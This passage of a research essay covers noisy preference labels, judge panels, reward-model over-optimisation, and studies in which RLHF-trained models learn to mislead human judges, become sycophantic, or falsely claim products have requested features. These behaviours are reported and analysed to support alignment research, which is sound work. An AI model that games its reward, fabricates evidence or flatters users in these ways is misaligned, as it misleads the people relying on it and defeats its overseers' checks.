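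The first reviewers often had to assume that a method would work, while later reviewers could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. One AI idea had excited reviewers partly because it proposed a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead. Researchers made the same substitution in five other AI ideas. Leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions, so these substitutions explain only a small part of the drop.

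An idea's first overall rating barely predicted its later one, which is more worrying for someone choosing between two ideas. The correlation was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Some of the mismatch also comes from disagreement between reviewers, and the later ratings are still opinions, though better informed.

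### Why judges can disagree but rank models the same way

MultiPref is a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Yet the experts' verdicts produced the same ranking of the six models as the crowdworkers' did.

Both can be true because a ranking averages thousands of verdicts. Suppose one model's answers are always a little better than another's, and judges pick the better answer 60% of the time. Any single verdict is unreliable, but over 1,000 pairs the better model will win about 600 and almost never fewer than 500. Averaging mostly cancels out errors that favour neither model, but not errors that consistently favour one. If experts and crowdworkers both like long answers too much, their rankings will still match, but both will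 place the wordiest model too high.

The matching order was also partly luck. Jha found that switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. Jha estimates that this figure would rise to 86% for ten models spread over the same range, and to nearly 100% for twenty.

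Research ideas show a similar pattern. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons of AI-written ideas from 105 computer scientists. Two scientists agreed about overall quality only 56.8% of the time, but the ranking of AI systems hardly changed when Chen and colleagues dropped a random half of the scientists. This shows that they had enough verdicts for a stable ranking, but it can't reveal a bias that most of the scientists share, since the remaining half would have it too.

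### Why agreement falls when solutions are close

Low agreement between judges may mean that the solutions are close in quality rather than that the judges are careless. The judge described earlier, whose side-by-side comparisons have an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, is right 69% of the time when the solutions are 1 point apart. Two such judges with independent errors agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). When the gap is 3 points, each is right 93% of the time and they agree 87% of the time.

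*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in long AI-written reports answering scientific questions. Experts agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing two systems of similar quality, and 73.1% when comparing the best of six systems with the worst. This is partly circular, because the researchers ranked the systems by the experts' preferences, and a system can come out far ahead only if experts tend to agree that it is better. The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Across all six systems, it was 55.0% when a tie from only one expert counted as a disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient rule.

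Jha looked for something similar in MultiPref and didn't find it. The experts' majority verdict differed from the crowdworkers' about half the time, whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. This may be because a strong model and a weak one often answer an easy question equally well, so the gap in quality between two models is a poor guide to the gap between two of their answers.

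### How to test a pool of judges

A lab that wants to know whether its judges can compare experiment plans should first decide how small an advantage over chance it needs to detect. It needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from someone guessing at random, and about 800 pairs if the judge is right 55% of the time. Adding judges doesn't make up for having too few pairs. If five people judge the same 45 pairs, the lab gets 225 verdicts, but the results still depend on which 45 pairs it happened to choose.

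The lab should mix pairs with known answers into the judges' ordinary work, so that nobody takes special care over them. It can make some by planting a flaw in the more impressive of two different plans, as long as the flaw is serious enough to settle which one is worse. This is more realistic than copying a sound plan and renaming the test file to scheming_test.py in the copy, because the new name will stand out if everything else is identical. Planted flaws can test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, so the lab should also include pairs of plans that it has actually carried out, even if it can do this for only a few. The judges shouldn't learn any answers until the test is over.

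The order of the two solutions also affects verdicts. The three AI judges that Jha tested reversed theirs on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed. Half of the human judges should see each pair in one order and half in the other, while an AI judge can judge it in both. Wen and colleagues counted a model's verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. Their human experts gave only one verdict per pair, so the test was stricter for the model. Under the both-orders rule, a judge that always picks the first solution scores 0% and one that flips a coin each time scores 25%, so the lab shouldn't treat 50% as chance.

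Finally, the lab should report results separately for easy and hard pairs. Judges who are right on 95% of 200 easy pairs and 50% of 100 hard ones are right 80% of the time overall, which hides that they do no better than chance on the hard ones. Disagreement among judges is a bad way to identify hard pairs, because a pair that every judge gets wrong would count as easy. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) instead sorted 11,488 pairs of research ideas into three levels by the gap between the ideas' benchmark results, relative to the spread of all results on that benchmark. On their test pairs, GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time, and a much smaller model they trained for the task was right 77.1% of the time.

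Each difficulty level needs enough pairs. Mule and colleagues had 494 test pairs at the hardest level but only 91 at the easiest, and with 91 pairs the margin of error can be as large as ten percentage points. If the lab can't collect many pairs at every level, it should put most of them at the hardest, since two solutions from the same model will often be close in quality.

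## Estimating what wrong choices do to a reward model

Suppose a lab finds that its judges pick the better of two experiment plans 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices may still learn to rank almost all plans correctly, or it may learn to score plans like Plan A above plans like Plan B every time. Which one it learns depends on whether the wrong choices are random or have a common cause.

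### What random errors do

Random errors are the simpler case. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability, describes the judges perfectly, but a faulty button records the opposite choice in a share e of comparisons. If judges prefer solution A with probability P, the data will show a preference for A with probability

e + (1 − 2e)P

This adds up two cases: the judge chose A and the button worked, or the judge chose B and the button failed. *ROPO* (2024) proves that direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, learns exactly these diluted preferences if every label is treated as correct.

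Suppose A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, and e is 0.2. Judges then prefer A 88% of the time, but the data show 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 73%. The reward model is fitted to the data, so it settles on the gap that would produce 73%, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. A still ranks above B, but the gap has halved. Here is the same calculation for other gaps:

| True gap | Judges who prefer A | Recorded preference for A | Fitted gap |
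|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Large gaps shrink the most, because with 20% of labels flipped no solution can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons. The order of the solutions stays the same as long as e is below one half. At one half the data contain no information about which solution is better, and above that the order is reversed.

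More data can make up for a weaker signal. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive an upper bound on a trained policy's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. To get the same guarantee as with clean data, a lab needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons when e = 0.2 and 25 times as many when e = 0.4. They also give a corrected training objective that on average equals the one for clean labels, but a lab has to estimate the flip rate to use it.

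Reward models seem to tolerate a lot of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and concluded that accuracy was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, though the models became less confident, with their predicted preferences drifting towards 50%. This fits the formula, since accuracy depends only on which solution scores higher. But "unaffected" is generous, because with 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. A model that was right 70% of the time and kept 79% of that accuracy would be right 55% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

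The policy can also get worse even when the order of answers is mostly preserved. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons after flipping some labels at random. A separate reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time when 10% were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. At the 30% flip rate, the correction from Chowdhury and colleagues raised the win rate only to 40.0%, even though it was given the exact flip rate. Luo and colleagues' method reached 55.1% by giving less weight to labels that the model in training contradicted. Their method also slightly beat ordinary training when they flipped no labels, perhaps because the original labels already contained mistakes.

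### When more votes make things worse

Asking several judges about each pair can reduce random error. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 25 judges is right about 85% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. Taking a majority vote increases accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time.

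A real dataset will contain both kinds of pair. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pairs are ordinary, and judges are right about them 90% of the time. The other 200 are deceptive, like Plans A and B, and judges are right about them 40% of the time:

| | One judge | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary pairs | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 200 deceptive pairs | 40% | 15% |
| All pairs | 80% | 83% |

A lab that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that voting had helped, even though wrong verdicts on deceptive pairs had risen from 120 to about 169. Training on the majority verdicts would also make the reward model favour the worse plan in these pairs more strongly. With one judge per pair, the better plan wins 40% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of −0.41. With majority verdicts, it wins 15% of the time, and the gap becomes −1.70. These figures assume that the reward model can recognise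 deceptive pairs, for example because the worse plan always has more test situations. If the lab trained on all 25 votes instead, the gap would stay at −0.41, so the model would still favour the worse plan, but by less.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A lab can estimate how much its judges' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

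effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. In the example with 1,000 pairs, φ is 0.25 because judges err much more often on the deceptive pairs. The 25 judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.6 independent votes.

Kohli had nine AI models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and by the formula, adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared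 with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes and did worse than its best member (92.7% against 95.5%). Simulated panels of ten people were worth four to six votes on the sentence tasks. But this comparison favours people, because their majority verdict defined the right answer, which hid any error most of them shared. The models are no longer the newest, so a lab should measure the correlation for its own judges.

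Human judges can share errors for reasons unrelated to the solutions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may shift what many raters reward in the same direction, and that averaging across raters would not remove such a shift. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect.

### Why patterned errors do more damage

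The same number of wrong labels does more harm when the errors follow a pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a language model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, after flipping labels either at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers. They then measured how often the model preferred the answer people had chosen:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
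|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The figures don't fall steadily, so small differences between them are unreliable, but the gap between the rows is large. A training method designed to resist noise beat standard training at every rate of random flips, but did worse than it once length-based flips reached 20%.

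Simulations by Luo and colleagues help explain this. In these simulations, a solution's score is a weighted sum of its features, so training can get either the size or the direction of the weights wrong. The fitted weights pointed about 9 degrees away from the true ones when the labels were correct, an average of 22 degrees away when labels were flipped at random, and an average of 34 degrees away when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature. Correcting for the overall flip rate improved the size of the weights but hardly changed the angle for either kind of flip. Luo and colleagues' method finds suspicious labels by checking which ones disagree with the model's predictions, so it needs a first fit that points roughly the right way. If the model has already learned to score longer plans higher, its predictions will match the labels of judges who prefer longer plans, and the method won't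 flag those labels.

Some consistent errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that shifting all the training ratings in the same direction did little harm to reward models, since only the gaps between scores matter. The policy may also be unable to exploit an error, which then behaves much like random noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checks, cites a case where leaky programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

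### Judges who don't notice that their choice has changed

All of this assumes that a judge has a definite preference, which the data records. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this assumption by adapting an experiment on choice blindness. In the original, people chose between photographs of faces, and 87% of the time they failed to notice when the experimenters swapped their choice for the other face.

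Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, participants saw their preferred answer again and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected instead. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star through the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

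This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and their original choices were still on record. The page showed only one answer, so spotting the swap depended partly on memory. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation fitted the answer the person had chosen, which suggests that people retained some of their original preference. In 42 cases it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a judge made a considered choice. Retesting people on the same pair a week later, which Wu lists as future work, would measure more directly how stable their choices are.

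Wu gave a similar test to fifteen AI judges from eight providers. After each judge chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When the first reply contained only the choice, four judges accepted the claim much more often, and the rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges rejected it almost every time, with or without reasons in the reply. Wu concludes that some models were only checking the claim against their earlier text.

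Most of the judges switched their choice when challenged. Wu correctly stated each judge's choice, said that the other answer was much better, and asked the judge to reconsider. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time, based on thirteen judges because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. A lab can avoid this problem by not arguing with its judges or telling them which answer anyone else prefers.

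### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models by training two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Both are far smaller than the reward models companies use. Wu flipped between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and tested the resulting models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the answers people chose and those they rejected, changed the most. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula above predicts that it halves at 25% if the true gaps are small and at a lower percentage if they are large, so the smaller model roughly fits, while the larger model's margin shrank less than predicted. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of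 labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Yet with 10% flipped, the smaller model disagreed on 11% of test pairs with the same model trained on unaltered labels. Some of that disagreement would occur between any two training runs, but it shows that many verdicts can change while accuracy stays nearly the same.

Wu then flipped 30% of labels in two targeted ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. If close pairs are the ones judges get wrong, as seems likely, random flips understate how much judges' mistakes harm a reward model.

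This result is also puzzling, because one would expect flipping clear pairs to matter more. If 55% of people prefer A to B, flipping the labels only changes the recorded preference from 55% to 45%, whereas flipping a clear pair might change it from 95% to 5%. Wu doesn't say which model measured the margins, which could make a big difference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength *improved* a reward model, because many of those labels were wrong. A low margin can mean that two answers are nearly equal, in which case flipping the label hurts the reward model, or that the label is a mistake, in which case flipping it helps.

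Finally, Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether flipped labels also worsen the answers a system produces. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a reward model picked the highest-scoring of the first N, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels graded the pick. Selecting with the model trained on unaltered labels raised the grade by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels and disappeared at 50%, because flipping half the labels makes them pure noise.

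Every reward model, including the one trained on noise, gave its picks higher scores as N grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but it is inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. So a reward model's own scores are no evidence that selection is working.

The study has other limits. Best-of-N only chooses among existing answers, while full training changes the policy repeatedly. The grader was itself a reward model, and the unaltered labels also contain errors. Wu puts their error rate at 10–15%, noting that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. That estimate looks too low, because if both groups erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in this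 dataset at 39%, though such estimates probably count some differences in taste as noise.

### Warning signs and what standard metrics miss

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. These normally come from the same judges, so the test contains the same systematic errors, and a model that learns the errors will score *better*. Here is how this and other checks respond to the two kinds of error:

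| What to check | With random errors | With systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out choices by the same judges | Falls slowly | May not fall at all |
| Reward margin, compared with a trusted earlier model | Shrinks | May stay large |
| Correlation between score and length | May rise somewhat | Rises if judges favour long solutions |
| Effective votes | Close to the number of judges | Far fewer |
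| Accuracy on pairs with known answers, by type of pair | Falls on most types | Falls sharply on the deceptive type |

The reward margin is worth tracking because it changes long before accuracy does, but interpreting it requires a baseline. Wu could reliably detect even 10% flipped labels by training five models on altered data and five on unaltered data, but a lab without unaltered data can't make that comparison. The correlation with length is easier to compute. In Wu's smaller model, it rose from 0.16 with no flipped labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu also reports a correlation of 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is based on rankings instead of raw values.

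There is a limit to how accurately a lab can identify individual wrong labels. Suppose a lab knew the true score gap for a pair and had to decide from one recorded choice whether that choice had been flipped, with even odds beforehand. Luo and colleagues show that the lab's chance of being wrong is at least 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. Labels on close pairs are therefore the hardest to check. When they trained a language model, their method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones, so at least half of the flagged labels were correct.

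Looking for patterns is more promising. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each comparison helps or harms a reward model's performance, and finds that this can reveal complex biases in how people label. But a lab needs validation pairs it trusts, because if the same biased judges labelled those pairs, their biased labels would look helpful. Pairs with planted flaws, or plans the lab has carried out, would work.

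Overall accuracy is still a useful rough guide. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or lower made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with an accuracy of 92% or higher improved it. The majority vote's 83% falls between these ranges, and a reader can't tell from it that the panel gets most deceptive pairs wrong.

Someone should also read a sample of the data. Wu recounts that a bug in the scoring of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of comparisons, put the wrong answer first in nearly half of all examples. Somebody found the bug months after release by inspecting the examples by hand.

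## Training a model against fallible judges

A judge's error rate depends on which solutions the judge sees, and training changes those solutions. A model rewarded for the judge's approval produces more of whatever the judge approves, including wrong solutions the judge mistakes for right ones. The error rate measured before training can therefore be far lower than the rate afterwards.

Suppose a judge accepts every solution that is correct or wrong but convincing, and rejects everything else. If 30% of a policy's solutions are correct and 5% are wrong but convincing, the judge accepts 35% of them, and 14% of the accepted solutions are wrong (5 out of 35). On a harder task, the policy's solutions might be correct only 5% of the time and wrong but convincing another 5%. Half of the accepted solutions are then wrong, because the judge accepts as many wrong solutions as before but fewer correct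 ones.

If training teaches the policy to produce only solutions that the judge accepts, 14% of *all* its solutions will be wrong on the first task and 50% on the second. This is a big improvement on the 70% and 95% that were wrong before training, but the judge now accepts every solution, including the wrong ones.

### When the judge slightly prefers the wrong solution

Correct solutions sometimes look worse than convincingly wrong ones, for example because they admit to more uncertainty. Suppose the judge on the first task accepts all the convincingly wrong solutions but only 90% of the correct ones. Suppose also that each round of training makes a solution more likely in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The policy's solutions then change as follows:

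| Rounds of training | Correct | Convincingly wrong | Obviously wrong | Judge's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 32% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 92% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 93% |
| 20 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 96% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 99% |

The first round of training improves the model's solutions a lot, but every later round makes them worse. The judge's approval rate keeps rising throughout, so a lab that watched only that rate would keep training. To know when to stop, the lab needs some solutions whose correctness it can check without the judge.

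The direction of the judge's preference matters more here than its size. If the judge instead accepted all the correct solutions and 90% of the convincingly wrong ones, 40 rounds would reduce the wrong ones to about 0.2%.

The example leaves out learning. A real policy can get better at the task, which adds correct solutions, or discover new ways to impress the judge, which adds wrong solutions that look convincing. A policy that writes experiment plans for judges who prefer larger experiments can easily add another 500 test situations. Noticing that a file name spoils the test is harder, and these judges wouldn't reward it.

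### Over-optimisation of reward models

The same rise and fall happens when a policy trains against a reward model. Past some point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the solutions get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

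They measured optimisation pressure by a distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later falls. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The usual penalty for drifting only had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

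Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from solutions unlike any the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error can't easily explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, solutions with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

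Direct preference optimisation is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits this method and similar ones, when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

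A lab also needs to know how much pressure its data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the lab allows. Once K exceeds about log M, more pressure brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, this means that a lab with twice as many comparisons can roughly double n. But by the same formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

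They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the peak scores closely. It also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the formula's square root.

The judge in these gold-model experiments was a model whose scores were correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its judge, but can't show what happens when the judge is wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention human labellers who choose options that only appear to match what they want.

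### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training also makes a model better at fooling people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story from QuALITY and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges.

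The human judges for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The judges for the programming task were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged solutions to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each solution came from the model before or after training, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

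During training, automatic stand-ins for human judges supplied the rewards. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model being trained earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

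Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the solutions were correct. The judges also made more mistakes:

| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong solutions accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
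| All verdicts that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

False positives, the wrong solutions that judges accept, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. Laziness doesn't explain the rise, because the judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

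The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made its mistake easy to find, so a judge comparing the two would probably have picked the trained model's program.

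### What the 2026 re-examination found

While trying to build on this experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

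The reward model had even less information, because it received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it couldn't check the argument or identify the correct answer. The policy usually couldn't determine the answer either. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

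They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, chance level for two options.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. Real judges have limited time and can't check every answer against a long text, and earlier research on oversight had also used judges who couldn't see the whole story. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and companies without a leading lab's computing power may have to do the same.

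This is only partly convincing, because judges in that earlier research had other help that this reward model lacked. The original paper also presents its training as standard practice and doesn't discuss the cuts, so a reader would assume that the policy could read the stories it was answering questions about.

The rerun covered only one of the three experiments and had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have found the retrained model's wrong answers more convincing. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but when they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be getting more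 persuasive.

The programming result is in less doubt. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long for the policy's input, and a limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

These people, within these time limits, still accepted more wrong solutions from the trained models. The reading experiments no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would try to give both models the text. They do show what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, which may also be the case for tasks where nobody has the deciding facts, such as predicting whether an experiment would catch a scheming model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training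 on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. They assume that the policy reaches the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In that result, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

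Heavy training can turn a mild preference among judges into something the model does almost every time. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. If judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer 0.405 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, where β is larger for heavier training. The trained model agrees 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10.

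More generally, let g be 1 when an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 when it doesn't. The change in how often the model agrees is

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

with both the covariance and the average taken over the untrained model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have a larger exp(βr). Under weak pressure, only the average rewards matter. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers dominate.

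Light and heavy training can change a model's behavior in opposite directions. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. The bad answers pull the average score for agreement slightly below the score for correction, so very light training makes agreement a little rarer. Heavier training, at a β of 10, makes the model agree about 98% of the time. A lab that tested a lightly trained model could wrongly conclude that heavier training would also make agreement rarer.

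The theory is about human judges, but the experiments used publicly available reward models. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistaken belief and had a model produce 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n selection chose sycophantic answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. Optimisation pressure therefore also makes truthful answers more likely where the reward model scores them higher.

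Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test the method. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

### Judges who rate advice before seeing the result

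Judges can also go wrong by judging too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. During training, an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations before learning whether the product had the feature it wanted. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customer's choices fell.

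The follow-up *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an assistant claimed that the cheapest product had a requested feature, before and after training. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The assistant's own probability estimates suggested that training had made it less likely to report the facts, not more confused about them.

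AI models were the judges here too, classifying the assistant's claims and rating satisfaction. In separate checks with 1,200 and 300 people, an AI judge of misleading language matched the human majority 70–90% of the time, though individual people agreed little with one another.

*RLHS* also includes a test with 200 people, who used one of two assistants in ten shopping scenarios. One assistant had trained on immediate ratings. The other had trained on ratings that the AI judge gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase:

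| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so collecting more immediate ratings would hardly have helped to identify the better one. The test shows that the timing of the AI judge's verdict made a large difference to real people, but it doesn't show how much harm training on immediate ratings did, because it had no untrained assistant for comparison. Simulating the outcome is practical for a purchase, where the main question is whether the product has a certain feature. It would be much harder for an alignment experiment, whose value may not become clear for years.

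### Rewarding persuasion directly

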